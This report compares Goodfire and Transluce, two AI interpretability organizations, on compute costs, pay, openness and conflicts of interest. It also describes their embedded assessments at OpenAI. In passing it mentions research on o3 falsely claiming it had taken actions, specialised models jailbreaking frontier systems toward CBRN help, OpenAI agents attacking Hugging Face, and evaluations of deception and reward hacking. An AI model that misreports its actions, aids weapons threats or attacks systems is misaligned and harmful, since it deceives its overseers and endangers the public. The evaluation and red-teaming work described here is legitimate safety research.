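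Without the last row, the total is under $5,000. GPU prices vary a lot, but even at three times the assumed price this would be a small project. The estimate leaves out the cost of generating the texts, which matters if researchers want to study the model's own answers. It also covers only one successful attempt. In a real project, researchers would try several layers, sets of texts and autoencoder sizes, and fifty attempts would cost over $200,000.

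Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the harvested activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote. The post illustrates the results with examples, so it is better evidence about the cost of harvesting than about the quality of the features.

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, names computing power and efficient code as bottlenecks in harvesting activations. In Goodfire's comparison, better code ran more than 25 times as fast on the same hardware, which suggests that the code matters more. The people who write it are probably the main expense. Three people earning $300,000 a year would be paid $75,000 for a month on the project, about fifty times the estimated GPU bill for the final run.

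### Which costs researchers can avoid

Storage is the easiest cost to avoid. Storing activations from all 61 layers for a month would cost almost thirty times as much as running the model again, so researchers should usually save only the layers they need. They can also train an autoencoder on activations as the model produces them, then discard the activations. Saving a single layer makes more sense, because storing its activations for two months costs about as much as another run.

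Researchers can also use fewer tokens. Goodfire says that tens of millions are enough to train a useful autoencoder on a smaller model, but that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. A smaller sample mainly loses examples of rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would turn up about 3,000 times in the tokens Goodfire used, but only 50 times in a sample of 50 million. This matters for safety research, which often looks for rare behavior.

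Someone who already knows what to look for can avoid most of the expense. A probe for a known behavior might need 5,000 labelled examples of 500 tokens each. One server running Goodfire's code could process them in about three minutes, so the labels would probably cost more than the computing.

Shared facilities help researchers who have no large servers. Commercial AI services are cheap partly because thousands of users share the same running copies of a model, but these services don't give users access to the activations. *NNsight and NDIF* describes NDIF, a facility that also spreads the cost of running models across many users. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs, and researchers send it short programs that read or change the activations.

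Neuronpedia saves people from repeating others' work by offering more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, including releases from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also hosts a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B that Goodfire built with investors' money, so a student or a nonprofit can find out which features respond to a sentence without renting a GPU.

But that autoencoder covers only layer 50, so anyone who needs another layer has to train a new autoencoder or hope that someone else releases one. Shared facilities are also poorly suited to customers' confidential models and to experiments that retrain a large model.

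Frontier developers work on a larger scale. A copy of an Anthropic job notice, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, mentions a pipeline for collecting "petabytes of transformer activations". One petabyte is 1,000 TB, about thirty times what Goodfire collected. Some of that scale may help with studying rare features and tracing computations across many layers, but an outside group can do a lot of research without it.

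### What Transluce's computing budget could buy

In its fundraising appeal, Transluce said it planned to increase its computing budget tenfold but did not give the starting amount. The best evidence is the 2024 tax data on Siviq, which show $482,543 spent on information technology in seven months. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 160,000 GPU-hours, or 31 GPUs running continuously. The true number was lower, because the category presumably also includes software and fees for using other companies' models. Still, the GPU time for Goodfire's harvest would have cost about 0.3% of the $482,543, so Transluce could have afforded it even in its first year.

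Ten times Transluce's 2024 spending on information technology would be about $8 million a year. The appeal allotted only $6.6 million to expanding existing research, including new engineers. Transluce therefore probably either spent much less than its full 2024 information technology total on computing or expected to get some of the increase in another form. For example, it allows itself to accept computing credits from AI developers if it discloses them.

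Transluce's ambitions have grown with its budget. It has advertised for an engineer to scale its training and inference systems to models of up to a trillion parameters. The engineer would help train interpretability assistants that predict and detect unexpected behavior from a model's activations. Transluce has already published research on models of that size, so it can run them.

Training its own large models would be much more expensive. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, one training run at the full scale of Transluce's July 2026 plan, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, would take

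6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations

The estimate for the final run is about 420,000 GPU-hours, or $1.25 million at the assumed price. That is almost 900 times as much GPU time as Goodfire's harvest. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would be cheaper, but the estimate leaves out trial runs and the production of a trillion tokens of data, either of which could cost more than the final run.

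Goodfire also wants to train models. Its *Research Lead, Training* (2026), a job notice from July, refers to the company developing and deploying its own models. Several training runs a year at about a million dollars each would fit within Goodfire's likely budget but would take up a large part of Transluce's. The argument that venture funding brings scale is therefore much stronger for training models than for studying models that others have trained.

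### What each employer pays

Transluce offers higher salaries than Goodfire for ordinary research jobs. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* posting lists $250,000 to $500,000 a year, while Goodfire's *Research Scientist* posting lists $200,000 to $400,000 plus shares. Anthropic, a frontier developer, offers a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000 plus shares for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job. For senior jobs, Transluce offers its *VP of Engineering* at least as much as Goodfire offers its research lead.

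| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | No |
| Transluce | AI behavior engineer | $310,000–500,000 | No |
| Transluce | Vice-president of engineering | $500,000–600,000 | No |
| Goodfire | Research scientist | $200,000–400,000 | Yes |
| Goodfire | Research lead, training | $400,000–600,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Interpretability research scientist | $315,000–560,000 | Yes |

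The midpoint of Transluce's advertised salary range for researchers is $375,000, compared with $300,000 at Goodfire and about $437,000 at Anthropic. Advertised ranges are only a rough guide to what people earn, since an employer may pay most hires near the bottom or go above the top for someone it badly wants. Anthropic's job notice seems to date from 2025, judging by the research it describes as recent, so its current pay may be higher.

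Goodfire advertises lower salaries than Transluce for some work with customers. It offers $220,000 to $315,000 plus shares for a *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences*. Transluce's AI behavior engineer does comparable work for governments, civil society groups and developers, and the lowest salary advertised for that job is close to the top of Goodfire's range.

Transluce's pay seems to have risen quickly. According to Siviq, Jacob Steinhardt received a salary of $162,500 in 2024 for at most seven months as chief executive, or roughly $280,000 a year if he was paid for all seven. The new vice-president of engineering will earn about twice that annual rate. Transluce said in its tax return that it set salaries by comparing itself with similar organizations and consulting independent advisers.

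Not all AI safety nonprofits pay this much. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of that charity's 2024 tax return, lists a research engineer at $192,000 and the executive director at $321,000. Salaries in the field have probably risen since then, but the gap suggests that Transluce sets its salaries with AI companies in mind. Funders therefore can't assume that a nonprofit will employ the same researchers for less than an AI company would.

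### What shares add

Shares in Goodfire can be worth more than Transluce's advantage in salary. Goodfire does not publish how many shares it grants, but a 0.1% stake, for example, would be worth $1.25 million on paper at its last valuation of $1.25 billion. Employees usually earn their shares over four years, so this stake would add about $310,000 a year. A 0.024% stake would be enough to make up the $75,000 difference between the midpoints of the two salary ranges.

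The paper value overstates what an employee can expect to receive at that valuation. Later funding rounds reduce everyone's percentage, which is called dilution. Staff also often receive options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, rather than the shares themselves. Before tax, an employee who sells everything when somebody buys the company receives about

s(1 − d)V − K

where s is the original stake, d is the fraction lost to dilution, V is the sale price of the company and K is the cost of exercising the options. If this is negative, the employee lets the options lapse and receives nothing. The table assumes a stake of 0.1%, dilution of 20% and an exercise cost of $300,000.

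| Sale price of the company | Employee's gain before tax | Per year over four years |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3.7 million | $925,000 |
| $1.25 billion | $700,000 | $175,000 |
| $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |

If Goodfire sold for $5 billion, roughly the price that OpenAI reportedly considered, the employee would earn far more than at Transluce. Even a sale at Goodfire's last valuation would more than make up for the lower salary. The employee would earn less than at Transluce if Goodfire sold cheaply or never found a buyer. Someone with a mortgage or a family might reasonably prefer Transluce's higher guaranteed pay. Having savings would make it easier to take the risk of joining Goodfire.

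Anthropic's offer is harder to match because its base salaries are higher than Transluce's and its shares now have a market price. Anthropic's employees are among Transluce's main donors, so a rise in Anthropic's share price may make it easier for Transluce to raise money but harder for it to hire.

Goodfire expects staff in the office five days a week, with one remote week a month, while Transluce's *People Operations Manager* job listing describes four days a week in the office. Transluce hires in San Francisco, but Goodfire was also recruiting for its New York office in July 2026 and has at least one researcher in London. This probably helps Goodfire hire people who don't want to move to California.

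### Who has moved where

Lee Sharkey, a prominent interpretability researcher, co-founded Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization that was then a nonprofit, and served as its chief strategy officer. Sharkey later moved to Goodfire. A profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, now lists Sharkey as a principal investigator there, and Sharkey's own forum profile gives London as the location.

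A line of research moved with Sharkey. In January 2025, Apollo published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's parameters instead of its activations. Sharkey's team has since worked on a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. A company can therefore benefit from donor-funded early research by hiring the person who led it. The nonprofit loses that person's future work, though the public still has the published method.

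More people have come to Goodfire from nonprofits. When it raised its Series B, Goodfire said its staff had left start-ups and nonprofits they had founded and had put academic careers on hold. It also lists professors on leave and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir.

Transluce has attracted people from frontier developers, which shows that shares do not decide everyone's choice of employer. MATS's *Neil Chowdhury* describes a member of Transluce's founding team who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Transluce says its technical staff include former Google DeepMind research scientists. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, previously led the US government's center for AI standards.

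In its appeal, Transluce said, "We regularly compete with top AI labs for talent and win." Its staff list makes this plausible, but the list leaves out everyone who turned Transluce down. Suppose it made offers to 30 people who also had offers from frontier developers, and six accepted. It could truthfully say that it regularly won, even though 24 people declined. Transluce hired Chowdhury from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI or another developer was competing for the same person at the time. A better test would be the share of candidates with competing offers who chose Transluce, and how many of them stayed for two years.

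### How many people each employs

Transluce has almost tripled its staff since 2024. In an undated notice for an operations job, it describes growth "from 15 to 30+ employees", and in the notice for a vice-president of engineering it gives a staff of 20, 14 of them technical. It now wants more than 40 people by mid-2027, which would mean adding more people in about a year than it has added since it began. In its advertisement for a people operations manager, it calls hiring the most urgent part of the job.

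Goodfire does not seem to publish its headcount, but its budget allows a very rough estimate. If half of its estimated budget of $37.5 million to $75 million a year goes to employees, at $360,000 each including benefits, it could support about 50 to 100 people. The website Fast AI Jobs listed 25 open positions at Goodfire in July 2026, more than Transluce's entire staff. Some Goodfire employees work on sales, product engineering and biology, so its lead in interpretability researchers may be smaller than its lead in total staff.

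Transluce's growth depends on funding as well as recruiting. If technical staff are paid $375,000 and other staff $175,000, with another 15% for benefits and payroll taxes, its present team would cost about $7.2 million a year. Excluding GPUs, a team of 40 with the same mix of jobs would cost about $14.5 million, more than the $11 million Transluce sought for all its work in its last published appeal.

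## What gets published, what gets sold and what is kept private

Outsiders benefit from Goodfire's and Transluce's spending on researchers and computing only if they can use or check the results. Since 2024, Goodfire has begun publishing more papers, some with code, but has become less open with its tools. Its record therefore only partly supports critics' worry that venture funding makes research less open. Transluce gives away more tools than Goodfire, though some of its work is also available only through its website.

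### What each side gains from publishing

Publishing research for free attracts staff, customers and investors, so a company has reason to do it when that attention is worth more than secrecy. It has the most reason to withhold engineering details that would save a rival work.

Goodfire's most publicised research of 2026 was free to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October, argued that researchers can study individual neurons directly. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reported that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. If publishing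 research helps to attract a buyer, it can be worth far more to investors than keeping the research secret.

The essay received news coverage before much of the evidence for it was published. Cammarata called it a working hypothesis and described some of its figures as preliminary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published a companion study with detailed measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), on November 10, three weeks after the news coverage.

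Nonprofits have a similar incentive, because donors and journalists also notice striking results. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce says it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. The appeal names four news outlets that covered the work and adds that the report "was viewed more on social media than the official o3 release". It would be much harder to raise money by describing a year of fixing software bugs or an experiment that found nothing.

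There are mild signs that having paying users affects which code Transluce maintains. In August 2026, Observatory, a toolkit for describing and changing a model's features, was still the most popular repository on Transluce's GitHub page. It probably has no paying users, and Transluce had last updated it in March. Transluce had updated Docent, which does have paying users, in late July. A few months without updates don't prove neglect, because some research code needs no further work once the paper is out.

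### What each has released

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Research list | 36 entries up to June 2026 | 29 entries up to November 2026 |
| Code | Includes two libraries for decomposing a model's parameters | 12 public repositories |
| Trained models on Hugging Face | 6, the newest from August 2025 | 14, the newest from March 2026 |
| Data | Activations from a robotics model and a set of data connected with DeepSeek's R1 | Neuron descriptions, a catalog of odd AI behavior, mental health conversations |
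| Main product | Silico, by arrangement with the company | Docent, online, with private versions for enterprises |

The two research lists are not directly comparable. Goodfire lists a paper and its summary as separate entries and includes links to joint papers with outside academics, while much of Transluce's list concerns behavior and incidents. The model counts are also a poor measure of how much each organization shares. Judging by their names, several of Transluce's 14 models seem to be variants from the same experiments, while each of Goodfire's six covers a different model.

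Goodfire calls its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B open source, but users have to accept Meta's Llama license. That license bans some uses and requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission. These restrictions make little difference to most researchers, but they mean the license does not meet the usual definition of open source.

Transluce publishes some of its code under permissive licenses. On its GitHub page, Observatory, the behavior catalog and the code for a project on models that explain their own computations have the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Its plugins for Claude Code have the similarly permissive Apache license. The page shows no license for Docent or for Circuits, a library that traces how neurons contribute to an answer. GitHub displays a license when it recognises a standard one, so these two repositories may have an unusual license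 or none. Without a license, people can read public code but generally have no right to change it and pass it on.

It is therefore unclear whether all of Docent is open source. The code is public, but Transluce says running one's own copy is "not a generally supported path today". It directs most people to its hosted version and offers to work with enterprises that need a private one. A university group with confidential transcripts might lack both permission to send them to Transluce and money for a private installation. If Transluce stopped running the hosted version, users without the engineering skill to run the code themselves would lose the tool. A clear license and instructions for self-hosting would advance the founders' aim of open tools more than another public demonstration.

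When Goodfire launched Ember, an earlier product, it promised to release the sparse autoencoders behind it within weeks. It did so in January 2025, but offered the feature labels through Ember's software kit. Without labels, a user knows that feature 4,012 is active but not what it represents. Goodfire has since marked its demonstration interface and API as deprecated, meaning people should stop relying on them. The autoencoders are still available because they were files that anyone could copy, and Neuronpedia later added its own automatic labels for the Llama 3.3 version.

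### What Goodfire has held back

Goodfire removed some features from its Llama autoencoders before releasing them. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed about 30% of features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures include dead features, which almost never become active, so the share removed for safety was smaller. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the real chat logs used in training.

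The removal probably did little to prevent misuse, because the chat logs were available to other researchers and anyone with a modest budget could train a complete autoencoder. The removal also took away features that could help detect harmful requests, such as those that respond to descriptions of crime. Safety researchers can ask for the missing features by email, but Goodfire decides who gets them.

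In *Our Approach to Safety*, Goodfire commits to filtering harmful features, monitoring use of its API and considering researchers' requests for access. This seems to be the closest thing Goodfire has to a publication policy, but it does not explain how the company decides whether to publish a new method. Transluce's founding letter commits more broadly to open tools that outsiders can vet, though this does not commit it to publishing every result.

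Other omissions seem more commercial. A mid-2026 copy of Goodfire's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no autoencoder newer than August 2025. It lacked the one Goodfire trained in early 2026 on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire may have withheld that autoencoder because it would be useful to rivals. However, its researchers had also become less convinced that autoencoders were the right tool, so they may have had less reason to polish one for release.

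McGrath's essay on intentional design leaves out Goodfire's training algorithms, so outsiders cannot test whether these algorithms keep the model interpretable, which is the main question critics raised. A company can reasonably keep its training methods secret, but it should then expect less trust in its safety claims about them.

Goodfire may never have published at least one report it promised. In December 2024, McGrath and colleagues said that a post on their improvements in steering would follow in the new year. None of the 2025 titles on Goodfire's research list matches. A paper on steering came out in May 2026, but its title suggests a different method. Outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire published the improvements under another heading, found them less useful than it had hoped, or kept them for Ember.

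Access to Goodfire's products has also narrowed. Programmers could use Ember online from its launch, but Goodfire tells people who want Silico to contact the company.

### Unflattering results

On the day Goodfire launched Ember, it published evidence of a weakness in the method it was selling. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model spoke like a pirate and got most of its facts right. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and style, still rated them highly, so a customer who relied on that score would have missed the errors.

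Goodfire has continued to criticise the tools it started with. In May 2026, it announced research on the limits of sparse autoencoders with the line "The most popular way to interpret AI is missing the bigger picture". The researchers found that these autoencoders can represent the curved structures inside models, but only indirectly. Publishing this carried little commercial risk, because Goodfire was no longer promoting Ember. The Andromeda example is better evidence of candour, since Goodfire published it while trying to win its first customers.

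Transluce has published some modest results too. In December 2025, Huang, Choi and colleagues introduced an activation-to-text method in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. One part turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions about the model's behavior. They reported that the concepts became easier to interpret with more training data, but at about the same rate as those of existing sparse autoencoders. They described their two most striking explanations, of a refusal and an arithmetic mistake, as preliminary.

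Transluce and Goodfire disclose limitations in their reports of progress, but neither seems to have published a report mainly about the failure of its own new method, although such failures must be common in a young field. A short public log of abandoned projects would help other researchers avoid repeating them. Transluce could ask donors to fund one, since, unlike Goodfire, it has no competitors who might profit from its mistakes.

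Open releases help because other people can find the faults, as happened with Transluce's automatic neuron descriptions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a Llama neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description did not mention "John", because it covered what activates the neuron and not what the neuron then does. Shone and Dunlap did not need Transluce's permission to discover this.

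### What an outsider could reproduce

A reader who wants to rerun an interpretability study needs the code, the training text, the model under study and a description of the method. Having the trained result also helps, because the reader can then check a finding without repeating the training, which is the most expensive step. The table shows which of these are available for a major study from each organization. Goodfire's study is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), and Transluce's is the work on concept decoders.

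| What a reader needs | Goodfire, May 2026 | Transluce, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Published | Published |
| Training text | Public collection, the Pile | Public collection, FineWeb |
| Model under study | Small enough to retrain | Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download |
| Code | Published | No link in the announcement |
| Trained result | Reader can recreate it with the code | Available to question online |

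Goodfire did better on this test, because a reader could rerun most of its study but would probably have to write the training code to repeat Transluce's. Transluce's online decoder has the advantage that people who can't program can ask it questions. But it runs on Transluce's server, and none of the models on Transluce's Hugging Face page is named as the decoder.

Braun and colleagues tried to split a model's parameters into small parts, each doing a small piece of the work. The parameters come in large tables called matrices. They wrote each matrix W as

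W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a simple part that detects one pattern, v, in the activations and adds another, u, in response. The remainder Δ is whatever the sum of the parts does not capture, and training keeps it small. For each word-piece, a second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, weakening or removing that part should not change the model's output.

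Someone repeating the study would go through these steps:

1. Install Goodfire's library and obtain or retrain the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Start with a rough set of parts for every matrix and run text from the Pile through the model.
3. Multiply each part by a number m, chosen between its importance g and 1. An important part stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can take any strength down to zero.
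4. Measure how far the model's predictions move. Do this with random choices of m, then search for the choices that do the most damage.
5. Adjust the parts and their importance scores so that the predictions barely move and as few parts as possible count as important. Repeat until the results stop improving.
6. Compare the number of important parts and the damage from the worst choices of m with the published figures.
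7. Use the parts to repeat the edit that Braun and colleagues made to the model's predictions of emoticons.

The search in step 4 is the main advance over the team's previous method. It is much more likely than random sampling to find cases where two parts cancel each other out. Removing both parts changes nothing, so a careless tester would conclude that neither matters, but removing either one alone would change the answer.

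The new parts need not match Goodfire's one for one, because training starts from random values. A successful reproduction would produce similar overall figures and allow the same edit. Differences in the text could also matter. Copies of the Pile have differed since 2023, when its hosts withdrew a large collection of books after copyright complaints.

Choosing other studies would have changed the comparison. Transluce published its Circuits library with its research on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a license that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Goodfire's Alzheimer's research would be very hard to reproduce because it relied on a customer's model and patients' data. A nonprofit working with the same customer would face the same restrictions.

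### Has commercial funding closed the research?

Goodfire has published faster since its $150 million funding round in February 2026. Its research list has 19 entries from the 16 months before the round and 17 from the four months after it. Goodfire was also hiring, so the number of papers per researcher may not have risen, but the investors did not stop the company from publishing.

Lee Sharkey's move from Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, to Goodfire is a more direct test, because he kept working on the same subject while his funding changed. Five months after Apollo published the first version of parameter decomposition, Goodfire released *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) with a library for repeating its experiments. The *SPD paper report* collects public logs of every run used in the paper, which is more detail than researchers usually provide. Goodfire also released code for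 the 2026 method.

This is good evidence that a venture-backed company can keep early research open. But a method that works on a 67-million-parameter model has little commercial value yet. If it starts to work on the models customers use, Goodfire will have much more to lose by publishing each improvement. It would then be worth checking whether Goodfire still publishes its newest code or whether Silico has a better version.

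Goodfire has so far been fairly open with its basic science and less open with the work closest to its product. Funders who want a particular tool to stay public could pay for it under a contract that requires a standard license. Such a contract would bind a company as well as a nonprofit, and would be more reliable than assuming that either will stay open without one.

### Findings that could speed up AI

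Some people argue that researchers should keep certain interpretability findings private because those findings would help developers build more capable models. For example, an explanation of why a network learns slowly might suggest a better design. Publishing it would give the idea to every developer, including the least careful, and nobody could take it back.

The case against secrecy is that other researchers can't check or build on a private result. Frontier developers have large interpretability teams of their own, so they may soon find the same thing. Secrecy meant to delay those developers would then delay them little, while slowing down outside safety researchers. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends largely on how long developers would take to make the discovery themselves, and on whether the discovery helps safety work more than it helps developers.

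Goodfire's hallucination research could accelerate AI development, because developers might use similarly cheap training signals to make models better at many other things. Goodfire published the method, but keeping it private would not have prevented this acceleration if Goodfire had sold it to customers. A company concerned about acceleration therefore has to decide whom to sell to as well as what to publish.

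Secrecy also benefits Goodfire commercially, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it withheld a finding out of caution or to protect itself from rivals. Goodfire could reduce this doubt by writing down in advance which kinds of findings it would withhold from both the public and its customers. It could also let an outside reviewer see the withheld work. In 2024, McGrath and colleagues promised safety evaluations as the basis for a Responsible Scaling Plan, a set of precautions that become stricter as the technology becomes more powerful. They reasoned that autoencoders for the open models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion. That judgment would need updating for current models.

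Transluce has less to gain financially from secrecy, so if it withheld a result and cited safety, people would have more reason to believe it. It also has less control over a tool once the code is public. Transluce recommends Docent for improving the software around AI agents and for comparing versions of a model during training, and both uses can make AI systems more capable. A report that an existing model lies or encourages delusions is much less concerning, because it identifies a fault without explaining how to build a stronger model.

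Transluce's more dangerous findings concern misuse. In its appeal, it says that small specialised models found ways to make every frontier system it tested help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Its GitHub page has a public repository called "jailbreaking-frontier-models". Security researchers usually tell the developer about such discoveries first, wait for a fix and leave the most dangerous details out of the public report. A delay of a few weeks or months can make a real difference, but it helps much less with a discovery that makes training more efficient, because developers have no fault to fix in the meantime.

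## How independent each side is of the AI developers

Goodfire and Transluce both depend on the frontier developers whose models they study. Anthropic has bought shares in Goodfire, and people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI gave Transluce more than a third of its 2025 revenue. Both also need OpenAI's permission to examine models that outsiders cannot download. Transluce publishes stricter conflict-of-interest rules and discloses more about its arrangements than Goodfire does, but its policies cannot guarantee it access to those models.

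### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A in April 2025. Goodfire does not seem to have published the size of Anthropic's stake, but it is probably small, since Menlo Ventures led the round and lead investors usually buy the largest share. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so Goodfire has an indirect tie to Anthropic as well. Investors often negotiate a board seat or a right to see a company's accounts, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has either at Goodfire.

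The stake probably matters little financially to a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic owned 1% of Goodfire, a $5 billion sale would bring it $50 million. The conflict of interest is mainly Goodfire's. If Goodfire found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it would embarrass a shareholder that might also become a customer or invest again. If Goodfire found a similar fault in an OpenAI model, OpenAI could suspect it of favouring Anthropic. OpenAI might also worry about its secrets reaching a competitor. Contracts can forbid that, and Goodfire would probably lose most of its customers if it broke one.

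There is no public evidence that Anthropic has influenced Goodfire's findings. However, Goodfire's main studies of language models have used open-weight models from Google, Meta, Ai2 and Moonshot, so they don't show how it would handle an embarrassing finding about Claude. When it announced the Series A, Goodfire planned "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers", so its investors, partners and customers may overlap. It does not seem to have published a conflict-of-interest policy for handling such overlaps.

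### Transluce's donors and its policy

Anthropic employees contributed 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and OpenAI employees contributed 6%. According to Transluce, all of this money was unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot directly cancel the donations. But many of the donors probably own Anthropic shares, which would lose value if Transluce's work seriously damaged the company.

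Transluce is at greater risk than Goodfire of losing money linked to Anthropic, because donors decide each year whether to give again, while Anthropic cannot take back what it paid for Goodfire shares. If Transluce's 2025 revenue matched the $11 million target in its fundraising appeal, Anthropic's employees gave about $3.5 million, enough to pay roughly eight researchers at the midpoint of Transluce's advertised salaries. Transluce does not say how many people gave this money. The number matters because a single large donor might stop giving over one unwelcome report, while fifty donors are unlikely to all do so.

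These donations could make Transluce more lenient with Anthropic or more eager to examine Anthropic's rivals. Transluce's mental health evaluation is some evidence against leniency, since Claude Opus 4 did about as badly as older models from OpenAI and Google. But this was a fairly easy test of Transluce's independence, because Claude Opus 4 was already more than a year old.

Transluce's policy mostly requires it to disclose and manage conflicts of interest. It may accept money from developers, including fees for evaluating their models, though it had carried out no paid evaluations by early November 2026. If it accepts a fee, it must disclose that, and it must require the developer to do the same whenever the developer uses the evaluation to reassure regulators or the public. Each year it must publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees.

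The policy is stricter about individual staff. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce then decides whether to remove them from the work or supervise them more closely. When Transluce publishes findings about a particular system, it must disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. A report on OpenAI's models would therefore have to mention the donations from Anthropic's employees as well as those from OpenAI's.

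The policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April would not count. The 38% figure may therefore understate how much of Transluce's income depends on developers' success.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an AI auditing organization, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. AVERI's policy would forbid the fees that Transluce's policy allows, but as described it would permit donations from developers' ordinary employees. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has raised the idea of funding audits from a pool of industry money. If someone other than the developers chose the auditors, no developer could punish a critical auditor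 by withholding its fee.

### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published the standard in December 2025. Under requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy that covers their independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so meeting AEF-1 is weaker evidence of independence than meeting a standard that someone else wrote.

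The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed conditions for embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside a developer with access to non-public material. According to its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developers and refuse any reward that depends on their findings.

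Transluce appears to meet these conditions at OpenAI. Goodfire is harder to judge. Anthropic owns a small stake in it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as ownership. Goodfire also sells the kind of tools it will use at OpenAI. If OpenAI became a large customer for Silico, Goodfire would probably fail the condition on other business.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires an evaluator to disclose that a developer's competitor owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares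 and leaves to start an evaluation organization. Their father invests in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Under its policy, Transluce discloses donations from developers' employees, which closes some of these gaps. The policy does not automatically remove someone whose sister owns shares in a developer or who is considering a job offer from one. Those cases depend on staff reporting the conflict and on Transluce's judgement. Job offers are a realistic problem because frontier developers recruit from the same small group of researchers and can pay them more. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its protocols for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and a developer.

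Bak-Coleman also notes that evaluators may soften a report because they want to be invited back. Transluce has this incentive because it intends to follow its six-week pilot at OpenAI with a fuller assessment in early 2027. The two have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while hoping for better access, which could affect the report even if OpenAI makes no threats. Disclosure does little to remove the incentive, but a legal right of access would do much more, as would a commitment from OpenAI to hold the second assessment whatever the first one finds.

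### What each agreed with OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI named Goodfire, Transluce, and the evaluation organizations Apollo Research and METR as its first embedded assessors.

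Transluce has published its terms in some detail. The main public source for Goodfire's terms is OpenAI's short description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve alignment | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
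| Access | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's platform | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | Undisclosed | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff approval | Undisclosed | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
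| Publication | Findings "as the collaboration progresses" | A final report that Transluce controls, with results on released models only |

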